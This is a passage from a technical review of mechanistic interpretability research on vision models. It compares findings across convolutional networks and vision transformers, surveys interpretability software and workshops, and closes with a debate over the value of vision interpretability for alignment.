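Some DINOv3 blocks responded to the lighting of a scene. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun and searched for blocks whose output changed with it. One block's activation followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another's followed the amount of shadow, whichever object was in view. Ordinary photographs come without exact lighting measurements, so rendered scenes are a sensible choice, just as drawn curves were for InceptionV1. But the researchers selected these blocks because they followed the light in these scenes, so testing them on new scenes would be more convincing.

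The only intervention was in the image generator SDXL. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer on down.2.1, the part of the U-Net that other researchers had linked to overall composition. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a fixed value during four denoising steps. Different values, all taken from real activations, gave different kinds of pretzel. For a hat, a man and a cup of coffee, they arranged the block's values on a grid and generated a picture at each point. Neighbouring points gave similar pictures, but the axes had no clear meaning.

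Using values that actually occur avoids the extreme settings common in SAE steering. But the results are example pictures, with no score or matched comparison with SAE features, so they don't support the paper's claim that single directions can't follow these curved shapes. The examples also test objects, not the orientation of a curve.

### The missing test on a vision transformer

No one appears to have published a repeat of the curve-block analysis on a vision transformer. The DINOv3 featurizers used the final layer, whereas the ViT's curve features were in the second layer. Repeating the analysis would mean training a block-sparse featurizer on an early layer and checking whether one block stays active for curves at every angle, as in InceptionV1.

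It would also need to move the curves within and across patches. Even a small movement changes the contents of a ViT's patch, and therefore the token. A ViT's curve block might have to represent position as well as orientation, which would turn the loop into a surface with more dimensions. The ViT could also have several blocks, each for curves in one part of a patch. The radial plots made so far can't distinguish these possibilities.

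## Which findings came from the architecture and which from images

Curve features appear both in InceptionV1 and in a vision transformer, which suggests that they come from images and not from convolution. The same reasoning can be tried on other findings:

- If two architectures trained on the same images both show a property, its cause is probably the images or the task.
- If the property disappears when the architecture changes, its cause is probably the architecture.
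- If convolutional networks lack the property but language transformers have it, the likely cause is the transformer, since a language model has never processed an image.

A property that appears in all three, such as polysemantic neurons, probably belongs to neural networks in general.

### Why the test is hard to apply

Published models usually differ in several ways. A difference in findings between InceptionV1 and CLIP's ViT, for example, could come from the convolution, the captions, the number of training images or the size of the model.

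Apparent differences between models can also come from the methods used to study them. Researchers first studied InceptionV1 through its neurons, but they mostly study ViTs through SAEs. Gorton used SAEs on InceptionV1 and found curve features that fill the gaps between its curve neurons. Without that result, the gaps would have looked like a difference between InceptionV1 and the ViT.

A controlled comparison would train a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size on the same images, with the same objective and augmentations (random changes to the training images), repeat the training with several random seeds, and then apply identical SAEs and test images to both. No study discussed here does all of this, and many compare pretrained models that the researchers downloaded.

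### 6,600 labelled features in three transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* surveys a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. All three are Base-size ViTs, so the architecture stays almost constant while the training varies. The survey covers 200 labelled SAE features per layer in each model.

They first checked whether the features were easier to understand than neurons. For each layer, they rated 640 displays without knowing whether each showed a feature or a neuron. An interpretable display scored 1, a doubtful one 0.5 and an uninterpretable one 0. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated features higher than neurons at every layer.

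The significance of SAE features being easier to interpret than neurons depends on which neurons were used. There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, optimised images to activate individual units. They got clear pictures from the 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP, but mostly noise from the 768-dimensional keys, queries and values in the attention layers. The MLP's hidden neurons would therefore be a stronger baseline for SAE features.

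Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early or late layers. Middle-layer features included the gap between two objects and vanishing points, which take some effort to recognise. The early layers had looked uninterpretable to people who displayed only whole images, because an early feature may be active on a single patch. Its meaning became clear once the display showed that patch.

Features for colours and lines dominated the early layers, and features for objects became common in the later ones. A feature in layer 5, for example, was active on the foreheads of many animals. The proportions were similar in all three models. The labelling is subjective, though the researchers cross-checked one another's labels.

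InceptionV1 has the same order, with colour contrast and edges in its first layer, then curves and simple shapes, then heads. Ghiasi and colleagues, using optimised images instead of SAEs, also saw textures give way to parts and then objects in a ViT. The order therefore holds across different architectures, training objectives and interpretability methods, which makes it one of the best-supported findings. The task may explain it as much as the images do, since a network that recognises objects in steps has to find their parts first.

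### Position features and the patch grid

Some features in the survey were active in one part of the picture regardless of its content. The researchers found them by measuring the mutual information between a feature's activity and the position of the patch. With $T$ patches, $q_p$ for how often the feature is active on patch $p$, and $q$ for the average over all patches,

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[q_p\log\frac{q_p}{q} + (1-q_p)\log\frac{1-q_p}{1-q}\right].$$

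A feature that is equally likely to be active at every position scores 0. On a 14×14 grid, a feature that is always active on the top row and never elsewhere scores 0.26. The researchers counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector. By the same formula, a feature tied to exactly one patch can score at most 0.03, so this cutoff misses the most precise detectors.

Position detectors in the early layers responded to particular rows, columns or small areas, and together they covered the whole image. Those in deeper layers were more diffuse. In one circuit graph, narrow position features in layer 0 fed into a broader one in layer 1, which contributed to a layer-3 feature for the left side of an object.

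Language models also have position features, which suggests that the transformer architecture causes them, but InceptionV1, a convolutional network, may have similar features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports features for animals on the left or right side of the picture. A convolutional network can in principle get position information from the padding around the image's edge. The paper's examples don't clearly separate where an animal stands from which way it faces, so it would be useful to measure the mutual information between InceptionV1's features and position.

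The ViT's first-layer feature for L-shaped corners responds only to corners that align with the patch grid, so shifting the photograph by half a patch could switch the feature off. This dependence on position comes directly from the architecture. The survey presents the feature as an example and doesn't count how many early features behave this way.

### Fine texture and backgrounds

The low frequencies in an image hold broad areas of light and colour, and the high frequencies hold edges and fine texture. When Ghiasi and colleagues removed the high frequencies from ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of ResNets (a common family of convolutional networks) fell sharply, while ViTs lost much less.

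*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) made a better-controlled comparison, using models trained with the same augmentations. On unfiltered images, ViT-B reached 82.0% accuracy, ResNet-101 81.6% and ResNet-50 79.8%. ViT-B was also the most accurate on images that kept only low frequencies. On images that kept only high frequencies, it did worse than both ResNets, despite having over three times as many weights as ResNet-50.

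That looks like an effect of architecture, but Bai and colleagues could change it without giving up the transformer:

- Training ViT-B to imitate a convolutional network raised its accuracy to 83.6%, mainly through better use of high frequencies.
- Transformers with convolution-like operations or several image scales matched ViT-B on low frequencies and beat it on high ones.
- RandAugment, which applies random transformations to training images, helped more with high frequencies than CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. CutMix helped more with low frequencies.
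- Training on images with small adversarial changes to their high frequencies raised accuracy to 83.0%, while the same procedure with low frequencies left it at 81.9%.

So a plain ViT with ordinary training tends to make poor use of fine detail, but transformers as a class don't have to.

Ghiasi and colleagues also compared how models use backgrounds. They masked either the object's bounding box or everything outside it, and measured how often the correct class was among the model's top five predictions.

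| | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

They conclude that ViTs use background information better and also depend on it less. A simpler possible explanation is that ViTs cope better with large blank areas, which both tests create. Filling the masked area with plausible content, as Żukowska and colleagues did for their circuits, would help to distinguish between these explanations. The models were also ready-made, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

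### Broad themes in CLIP

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that a convolutional version of CLIP had multimodal neurons, which respond to the same person or theme in photographs, drawings and written words. Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for similarly broad themes in a CLIP ViT. One responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players. In ViTs trained as classifiers, they instead found neurons for single objects or common backgrounds.

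The broad themes persisted when the architecture changed but disappeared when the training changed. Captions are the obvious explanation, because they describe moods and subjects that ImageNet's class names leave out. CLIP also learned from far more pictures, which could also explain the difference. Evidence from DINOv2 slightly favours captions, because that model learned from 142 million images without text, and Stevens and colleagues found no equivalent in it of CLIP's feature for Brazil.

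However, the two CLIP studies used different tests. Ghiasi and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and optimised images, which can't show whether the "music" neuron also responds to the written word "music". Lim and colleagues' SAE feature for the word "MILK" shows that a CLIP ViT represents writing, but not that it uses the same feature for a glass of milk. Testing both encoders on the same photographs, drawings and written names would be a fairly easy way to settle this.

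### Branches and bands in InceptionV1

Related features in InceptionV1 tend to be in the same parallel branch of a layer, as the curve neurons are. The Circuits researchers called this branch specialisation. Bozoukov looked for it in five middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, by training a TopK SAE on each whole layer and checking which branch's neurons each feature used.

In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch held features for complex shapes. In the next two layers, the 5×5 branches held many features for animals in particular poses or positions, and after that, many for body parts and particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in a 1×1 branch. Bozoukov traced a circuit through the 5×5 branches of successive layers and argues that branches with the same filter size specialise in similar things.

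In mixed4d, animal features had about 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, which contains 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, or 12%. These shares are hard to interpret because the level expected by chance depends on how weight was measured. A feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12% of its squared length in that branch, but 35% of its length. Bozoukov describes one share as part of a feature's "total norm", which suggests length, so the lower shares may be only slightly above chance. Measuring the same share for random directions would resolve this.

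A ViT has no branches with different filter sizes. Its closest equivalent is the set of attention heads in a layer, and Gandelsman and colleagues found CLIP heads that seem to specialise in location, shape or counting. But all the heads in a layer have the same form, so differences in filter size can't explain this specialisation. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that other ViTs often spread a property over many components. Whether separating a layer into parallel parts generally causes specialisation remains open.

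Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1 and some similar networks. The Circuits researchers linked it to the global average pooling that follows, which discards spatial position. None of the ViT studies discussed here tested for an equivalent, and it isn't obvious what one would look like, because a ViT's weights aren't laid out in a spatial grid as convolutional weights are.

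A related question is when a ViT discards spatial layout. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept the CLS token apart from the patches until the last of 12 blocks, accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 78.6%. Applying the classifier to single patches after that block gave an average accuracy of 75.8%. They conclude that the last block works like a learned version of a convolutional network's average pooling. If so, the earlier layers might contain some structure that preserves position, as the bands are thought to do.

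### High-norm tokens and registers

Some patch tokens in ViTs have a far higher norm than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these tokens in both supervised and self-supervised models, mostly in uninformative background areas. They propose that the model reuses these patches as storage for its internal computations. Registers, which are extra tokens added to the input, give it somewhere else to do this. Models trained with registers had much cleaner attention maps.

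In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on more models. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the highest norm in each model, then trained linear classifiers to predict either a token's position in the grid or the image's class from that token alone.

| Model | Position, normal tokens | Position, outliers | Class, normal tokens | Class, outliers |
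|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

DINOv2-G, the giant model that the original study focused on, fits the storage explanation well. Its outliers contain little information about their own location and a lot about the whole image. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, the outliers also predict the class better than ordinary tokens do, but the loss of position information is much less clear. DINOv2-S has no high-norm tokens, so its "outliers" are the top 2% of an ordinary distribution.

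Swin and PVT are transformers that process images at several scales, and their high-norm tokens behave differently. PVT's perfect position score may mean only that its outliers always appear in the same place. If so, a classifier could learn the position without using any information about the image.

Darcet and colleagues had associated high-norm tokens with large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in several small ones too. OpenCLIP-B has them and DINOv2-B doesn't, although both are Base-size ViTs. So the transformer design isn't enough to produce them, and something in the training must matter too.

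*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) connects the high-norm tokens in ViTs with attention sinks in language models, which are tokens that also have high norms and receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. The paper identifies neurons that create the high-norm tokens in ViTs and edits their activations to move the high norms off the image patches, without retraining. Seeing the same behaviour in text and image models suggests that transformers are prone to it.

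The argument is incomplete without a test of convolutional networks, which Baxevanakis and colleagues did not include. These networks have no tokens, but one can measure the norm of the activation vector at each position in a layer. Bozoukov sampled the ten positions with the highest norm in each image to avoid training on backgrounds. This is weak evidence that convolutional networks differ from vision transformers, because the method makes sense only if InceptionV1's high-norm vectors are on the objects.

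### The findings sorted

| Finding | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Language transformers | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, edge and curve features | Yes | Yes | No equivalent | Images |
| Detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture | Yes, in InceptionV1 | Apparently not retested | No equivalent | Unknown |
| Simple features early, objects late | Yes | Yes, with three kinds of training | Not directly comparable | Images or task |
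| Position features | A few possible examples | Yes | Yes | Mostly the transformer |
| Corner features tied to patches | No patch grid | At least one | No equivalent | Architecture |
| Poor use of high frequencies | Less so | Yes in plain ViTs, but training changes it | Not applicable | Architecture and training |
| Branch specialisation | Yes, in InceptionV1 | No branches; some heads specialise | Some heads specialise | Unknown |
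| Weight banding | Yes, before average pooling | Apparently not retested | Apparently not retested | Probably architecture |
| Polysemantic neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neural networks in general |
| Neurons for broad themes | In CLIP | In CLIP, not seen in classifiers | Not comparable | Captions or amount of data |
| High-norm tokens | Apparently not retested | In many models | Yes, as attention sinks | The transformer, with some kinds of training |

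Polysemanticity is the only entry for which how much a model has matters more than whether it has any. The 6,600-feature survey describes ViTs as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, citing earlier work. That seems plausible for the residual stream, but a fair comparison would require deciding which of a ViT's units count as neurons. SAE features depend on a similar choice, because the number active on each patch varies with how researchers train the SAE.

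### Features matched across models

Comparing labels is a crude way to look for shared features, because two people may both write "edge" for units that behave differently. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) instead runs images from a GAN (an older kind of image generator) through other vision models and compares each unit's activation map with those of the GAN's units. Two units match if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. A Rosetta neuron is a GAN unit that has a match in every other model.

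Matching individual units across models requires no labels, and a match between a convolutional network and a transformer would be good evidence that a feature comes from images. However, this method would miss any feature that one of the models spreads over several neurons.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses that problem by learning one set of concepts for several vision models at once. Training a separate SAE for each model and matching the features afterwards takes more computation and provides no direct way to translate a concept from one model to another. However, joint training risks biasing the SAE toward common concepts, so the shared concepts need to be checked in each model separately.

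### Larger models are not easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested how well people could understand units in nine models, using the two most common ways of explaining a unit. Neither a larger model nor a larger dataset made units easier to understand, and the newest models even seemed harder to interpret than older ones. Bigger networks might have been expected to be easier to interpret if all networks learned the same features and bigger ones had more room for them.

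Three years later, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that an average over neurons can hide two opposite trends. They compared transformers in pairs, matching two MLP neurons when each was the other's most strongly correlated neuron in the opposite model. In vision, they ran 50,000 generated images through the models and matched neurons in image generators with neurons in encoders of up to 5 billion weights.

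In both vision and language models, the number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest vision models had about 15 times as many neurons as the smallest (600,000 versus 40,000). With an exponent of 0.6, they would have about five times as many matched neurons, so the matched share would be a third as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no clear trend.

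GPT-5.4 then judged whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had one thing in common. In larger OpenCLIP models, a higher share of the matched neurons had a single meaning, but a lower share of the unmatched ones did. Most neurons are unmatched, and more so in larger models, so a random sample from a large model could have no higher share of single-meaning neurons than one from a small model. That would be consistent with what Zimmermann and colleagues found.

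Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of limited capacity. Suppose the feature ranked $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how far a single neuron is devoted to it. A network with $N$ neurons then maximises

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N .$$

The solution is $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta}-1$ for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 2$, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of isolated features and makes those already isolated cleaner, while the rest stay mixed together.

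The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.4 to 2, but nobody measured $\beta$ independently, so the model could have fitted almost any exponent below 1. Its prediction that the two groups of neurons separate is a better test. The evidence for this separation in vision depends on a language model's judgement of the images that activate each neuron most strongly, but the hand-sorted crops for InceptionV1's curve neuron showed that a neuron can look much purer at its strongest activations than overall.

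All the vision models in the 2026 study are transformers, so the study can't explain why the newest models in the 2023 experiment were harder to interpret than older ones. The cause could be their design, their training or both. Repeating the matching on a family of convolutional networks of increasing size would at least show whether the two trends also occur without a transformer.

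## Software, released weights and the research community since 2023

To repeat these comparisons on another model, researchers need a way to read and change its activations, and preferably an SAE already trained on it. Language-model researchers have had both for several years. For vision transformers, most shared software dates from 2023 or later, and many groups still write their own.

### What a hooked model is

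A neural network normally returns its output and discards the intermediate values. A hook is a function that the software calls at a chosen point in the computation. It receives the activation at that point and can save or replace it. A hooked model has named points for attaching hooks throughout the network, such as at each attention head's output and in the residual stream after each block.

Researchers write most of these models in PyTorch, whose built-in hooks attach only to whole modules. An attention layer is often a single module, so reaching one head takes extra code. Module names also differ between models, so a script written for one ViT may fail on another.

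TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created for GPT-style language models, loads published weights into a single implementation called HookedTransformer, so the same analysis code works on every supported model.

Public SAEs save researchers the time it takes to train their own. *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, by HugoFry, describes an SAE trained on a CLIP vision transformer. A reader who tried to reproduce it estimated, after starting the run, that training would take about a week, whereas downloading the weights takes minutes.

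In the paper introducing the Prisma library, Joseph (2025) and nine co-authors say that good tools and public weights helped drive recent progress on language models, and that the lack of them has held back work on vision. That's plausible, though their library was meant to fill this gap. Language models also attracted far more researchers over the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to software.

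### A patching experiment in Prisma

Prisma applies the TransformerLens design to vision transformers. Joseph's experiment that turned a "tabby cat" prediction into "Border collie" shows how a researcher uses it:

1. Load a ViT-B/32 as a HookedViT. Prisma copies the published weights into its own implementation, which contains the hook points.
2. Run the model on the collie photograph with caching switched on. This returns the usual 1,000 logits and a dictionary of activations. The entry for the residual stream after one block holds $50 \times 768 = 38{,}400$ numbers.
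3. Look up the output of head 4 in layer 11 at the CLS position. Since 12 heads share 768 dimensions, this is a vector of 64 numbers.
4. Write a hook function that replaces the matching 64 numbers with the saved ones, attach it at the same point, and run the model on the cat.
5. Compare the logits with those from an ordinary run on the cat.
6. To see which features the cat activates, load a trained SAE and apply it to the cat's cached residual stream. HookedSAEViT, an extension of HookedViT, can also place the SAE inside the model. Later layers then receive the SAE's reconstruction, and the researcher can change single features with hooks.

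Training a new SAE takes much more storage if the activations are saved first. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images produce about 64 million vectors per layer in ViT-B/32, which take up roughly 200 GB at 32-bit precision. ViT-L/14 has more tokens and wider vectors, so its activations take up about 1.35 TB per layer.

### Prisma's history and contents

The first version of *ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023) was much simpler than later ones. It consisted of a plain vision transformer and code for training it on small tasks, and Joseph offered $5 to $20 to anyone who found a conceptual error. The release note for version 0.1.0, reproduced in Safety's *Vit-prisma* listing, describes that version as a snapshot taken before the code was rewritten to resemble HookedTransformer.

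Joseph announced the rewritten library in March 2024, in a post written with Nanda. The project had developed in Blake Richards's lab at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in the community around MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. At that point Prisma supported ordinary ViTs, a small version of CLIP and a video transformer. It came with nine tiny ViTs for testing and a list of open problems sorted by difficulty.

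By April 2025, Prisma could load more than 75 image and video transformers, and its developers had released more than 80 SAEs. They had also added transcoders for CLIP and code for training SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders (sparse dictionaries that several layers share). The toy ViTs now had one to four layers. Some contain only attention layers and are the closest visual equivalent of the small language models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021.

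Prisma's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights, listed 372 repositories in November 2025. Judging by their names, many come from sweeps, in which the developers trained similar SAEs on different layers or with different settings. One name contains "vanilla", "x64" and "11-hook_resid_post", indicating a plain ReLU SAE with 64 features per dimension, trained on the residual stream after block 11. Others contain "waterbirds" or "celeba", after the two datasets on which Joseph and colleagues tried to remove misleading features. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many different image models the SAEs cover.

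### What the other tools can do

The package saev, by Stevens and colleagues, has a narrower purpose. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev* guide divides a study into six steps, and the package handles the first three: recording activations, training the sparse autoencoder and displaying its features. With some help from the code, the researcher then proposes a pattern, builds a dataset to test it, and confirms or rejects it. Stevens and colleagues adapted saev from HugoFry's code, which HugoFry had adapted from Joseph Bloom's code for language models.

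Overcomplete, a library by Thomas Fel, also focuses on learning dictionaries from vision models. It includes the archetypal SAE alongside standard SAEs and older methods of finding concepts. Researchers can use it to compare dictionaries but would need other software to trace a circuit.

NNsight lets users read or change values inside a model without rewriting its original PyTorch code, so it works on architectures that nobody has rewritten with hook points, including diffusion models. However, users have to learn each model's own names for its parts. NNsight comes from the same project as the National Deep Inference Fabric, an effort led by David Bau at Northeastern University to let scientists experiment on models too large for their own computers.

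Some interpretability tools are built specifically for vision-language models. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP because the existing tools for text needed considerable changes. *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM.

The hardest part of training cross-layer transcoders is the amount of computation. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the language model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours by dividing the features among eight H100 GPUs. Saving the activations for 300 million tokens would have taken about 20 TB. Compression and 8-bit rounding reduced this to about 4 TB, though the rounding adds a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

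Draye and colleagues report results only for language models. The training method works on vectors and should apply equally well to image patches, but loading images and displaying features would require new code, since the current interface shows the words that activate each feature. CLT-Forge also treats attention patterns as fixed, which would leave the same gap as in the circuit-tracing work on CLIP.

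| Tool | Main use | Image models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | Caching, patching, SAEs and transcoders | ViTs, CLIP, video transformers | Image generators |
| saev | Training and viewing SAEs | ViTs | Circuit tracing |
| Overcomplete | Training and comparing dictionaries | Vision encoders | Circuit tracing |
| NNsight | Reading and changing activations | Most PyTorch models, including diffusion models | Common names for components |
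| Spectra | Studying vision-language models | Four model families | Image encoders on their own, and generators |
| CLT-Forge | Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs | None reported | All vision models |

Diffusion models have the weakest software support. Hooks have to distinguish between denoising steps, and U-Nets and diffusion transformers have different components to name. Most researchers have relied on code written for one paper and one or two models. The SDXL Turbo demo pages make it easy to try features others have found, but they can't replace a library for running new experiments.

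### Maintenance in late 2026

TransformerLens has since moved away from the design that Prisma copied. That design used a single shared implementation, so developers had to reimplement every new architecture, according to the project's migration guide. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead puts a common interface over existing models. It supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models (TransformerLens, 2026). The old HookedTransformer still works, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

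HookedViT has the same problem with new architectures, and Prisma has fewer people to deal with it. Snyk's *vit-prisma* listing showed nine contributors and 179 GitHub stars in late 2024. According to Safety, the packaged version from March 2024 was still the latest in April 2025, so users who wanted the newer SAE tools had to install them from source. Prisma's last major release appears to have been in 2025, and it's unclear whether anyone still maintains the library.

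TransformerLens may take over some of its work. A copy of the code on GitCode shows that in about August 2026 developers checked several ViT models and improved the vision tests. In June, however, its developers still described it as a library for generative language models, and support for loading ViTs doesn't provide SAEs for them.

### Which models have public SAEs

Prisma can load far more models than it has SAEs for. The SAEs and transcoders in the 2025 paper cover only two Base-size encoders, CLIP's ViT-B/32 and DINO. The CLIP transcoders stop at layer 10, counting from 0, so a researcher who wants to trace features through the last MLP has to train a transcoder for it. Prisma also supports video transformers, but the paper has no SAEs for them.

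*A Suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* adds eight SAEs for different layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14. Each has 65,536 features and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The researchers described their findings as preliminary. Prisma's Hugging Face page also lists an SAE for the much larger CLIP ViT-bigG, but one SAE isn't enough to follow features from layer to layer. None of these collections provides a full set of SAEs for a large encoder such as DINOv2-G.

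There is some evidence that researchers reuse released weights. Qin and colleagues compared Sparse CLIP with a Prisma SAE, which saved them from training their own baseline. But most of the SAE and transcoder studies discussed here trained new dictionaries, which may be unavoidable when a study needs a particular layer or a new architecture. As a result, differences between papers can come from the dictionaries as well as the models. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) promise to release the code and models for *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, which would give researchers more to reuse but wouldn't make results easier to compare.

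In November 2025, Prisma's page showed 71 downloads for the ViT-bigG SAE and 12 for one of the ImageNet SAEs. These low figures give little reason to think that Prisma's SAEs have become a standard resource, although they cover only two of the 372 repositories and downloads are a poor measure of scientific use.

### Workshops and research groups

Around the start of 2023, Nanda included image models in a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. He asked which methods for transformers would work on ViTs, and whether diffusion models use different circuits at different noise levels. Researchers have made progress on both. Other problems, such as whether curve detectors form suddenly during training, seem to have attracted less attention.

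The field got its own workshop at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, in June 2025. In their proposal on the funding platform Manifund, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, the organisers said they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. They said the community was small because language research had closer ties to AI safety. The programme included a tutorial on Prisma.

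The CVPR 2025 workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* published 11 papers in its proceedings, including Bozoukov's study of InceptionV1, not counting a second track for work that had already appeared elsewhere. For comparison, a general interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, attracted over 600 people in 2025, according to ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

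In 2026 the organisers widened the workshop's subject to how vision models learn, represent and reason, and renamed it *How Do Vision Models Work?* (CVPR, 2026). It again published 11 papers, on topics such as registers in DINO and the residual stream of diffusion transformers. Chatzoudis and colleagues presented their cross-layer transcoders at a CVPR workshop on explainable AI. UC San Diego's *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), a CVPR tutorial held the day before the main workshop, described interpretability as fragmented and lacking standard evaluation methods.

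A few connected university groups produced much of the work on CLIP and image generators. When the organisers wrote the 2025 proposal, Gandelsman and Dravid were PhD students of Alexei Efros at Berkeley, and Gandikota was a student of Bau. The other organisers came from MIT, Oxford and Adobe. Ohio State and Mila also have groups in the field, as does Goethe University Frankfurt, whose *Mechanistic Interpretability* page describes projects on how vision-language models locate objects and infer the scene around them. The company Goodfire has built tools that use features to steer image generators.

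Universities and public research funds pay for much of this work. Joseph credits Richards's lab, which drew on Canadian research funds and money from the Bank of Montreal. The German research ministry supported CLT-Forge, as did philanthropic funders that back AI safety, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Some of the most widely used infrastructure depends on small grants. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* proposal requested $10,000 for TransformerLens maintainer Bryce Meyer to program the library's redesigned interface and bring it to beta within two months. For the 2025 workshop, Nanda recommended a little extra money for things like dinners, to help junior and senior researchers meet, though he expected the workshop to go ahead anyway.

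## The case for and against vision interpretability in alignment research

Many people work on interpretability because they expect it to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The dispute over whether image models deserve much of their time dates from March 2024, when Joseph announced Prisma on the Alignment Forum and readers argued about it in the comments.

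### The exchange under the Prisma announcement

Joseph called developing interpretability outside language "crucial" for safety and alignment. Sora, Gemini and Claude 3 could handle images or video, and Joseph expected artificial general intelligence to do so too. Researchers who could interpret only such a system's use of language would understand only part of it.

One critic in the comments agreed that future systems would be multimodal but did not accept that this made the work crucial. The critic wrote that mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main obstacle was showing that it could work at all. In the critic's analogy, many countries will need nuclear fusion plants, but that's a poor reason to study how to build them outside the US before anyone has one that works. The critic still considered other modalities a reasonable way to diversify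 research and thought it made sense to check whether they posed extra obstacles.

Joseph answered "I mostly agree" and said the comment might change how the project was described. This reply settled much of the argument about urgency, but not whether studying image models is likely to help alignment research.

Another reader objected to the critic's standard, saying that interpretability aims to explain models, not to outperform other methods. The reader cited in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as something interpretability had explained. The critic doubted that it had, and another commenter was also still confused about in-context learning. The critic then proposed a clearer test, that a useful method should do some specific task better than existing methods, at least in a test setting. The critic said that interpretability in a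 broad sense often passes this test and mechanistic interpretability "basically never does", though a field can deserve investment before it has any applications.

People had already made the same complaint about language models. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, included an opening position that current work wasn't useful and failed to explain much of models' performance. The objection therefore applies to the whole field rather than to vision specifically.

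### Small models, known answers and concepts without names

One commenter was more positive about image models, mostly image generators and autoencoders, because lessons from them might carry over to language.

Image models are small for what they do. Stable Diffusion is much smaller than a language model that does comparably impressive things, and the autoencoder that compresses its images is smaller still. One commenter thought that understanding even this autoencoder fairly well would be a huge deal, but researchers have mostly studied Stable Diffusion's denoising network and text encoder.

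The small size of many vision models lets researchers train hundreds of dictionaries on a single model. But the amount of computation also depends on the number of tokens. An image has so many that circuit graphs often average over patches, and one graph for the image generator FLUX took longer to build than one for Gemma's language model.

Some vision models have a known best output. An ideal autoencoder returns exactly the picture it received. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a small network that stores one scene and returns what is at a given position, so a researcher who builds the scene in 3D software can look up the right answer at any point. Nobody knows the ideal next-word probabilities for a language model, so a researcher can say that a component made a word more likely but not whether it should have.

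Vision researchers have used a weaker version of this idea. They drew curves at known angles, fitted coloured shapes to patches and moved a simulated sun over 3D models, so they knew what was in each picture but not what the model should ideally have computed from it. Even knowing the best output wouldn't identify the mechanism. For example, Schaffer and colleagues' toy transformer gives the same class scores whether its internal map is normal or inverted.

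Models use concepts that people have no words for. Circuit research on language models usually starts with a familiar concept and looks for the circuit behind it. One commenter suspected that this misses much of what the models do, and coined "frobnoloid" for a category that is useful to a model but that people have never named. Such categories should be harder to ignore in images, because people can recognise far more structure in a picture than they can name.

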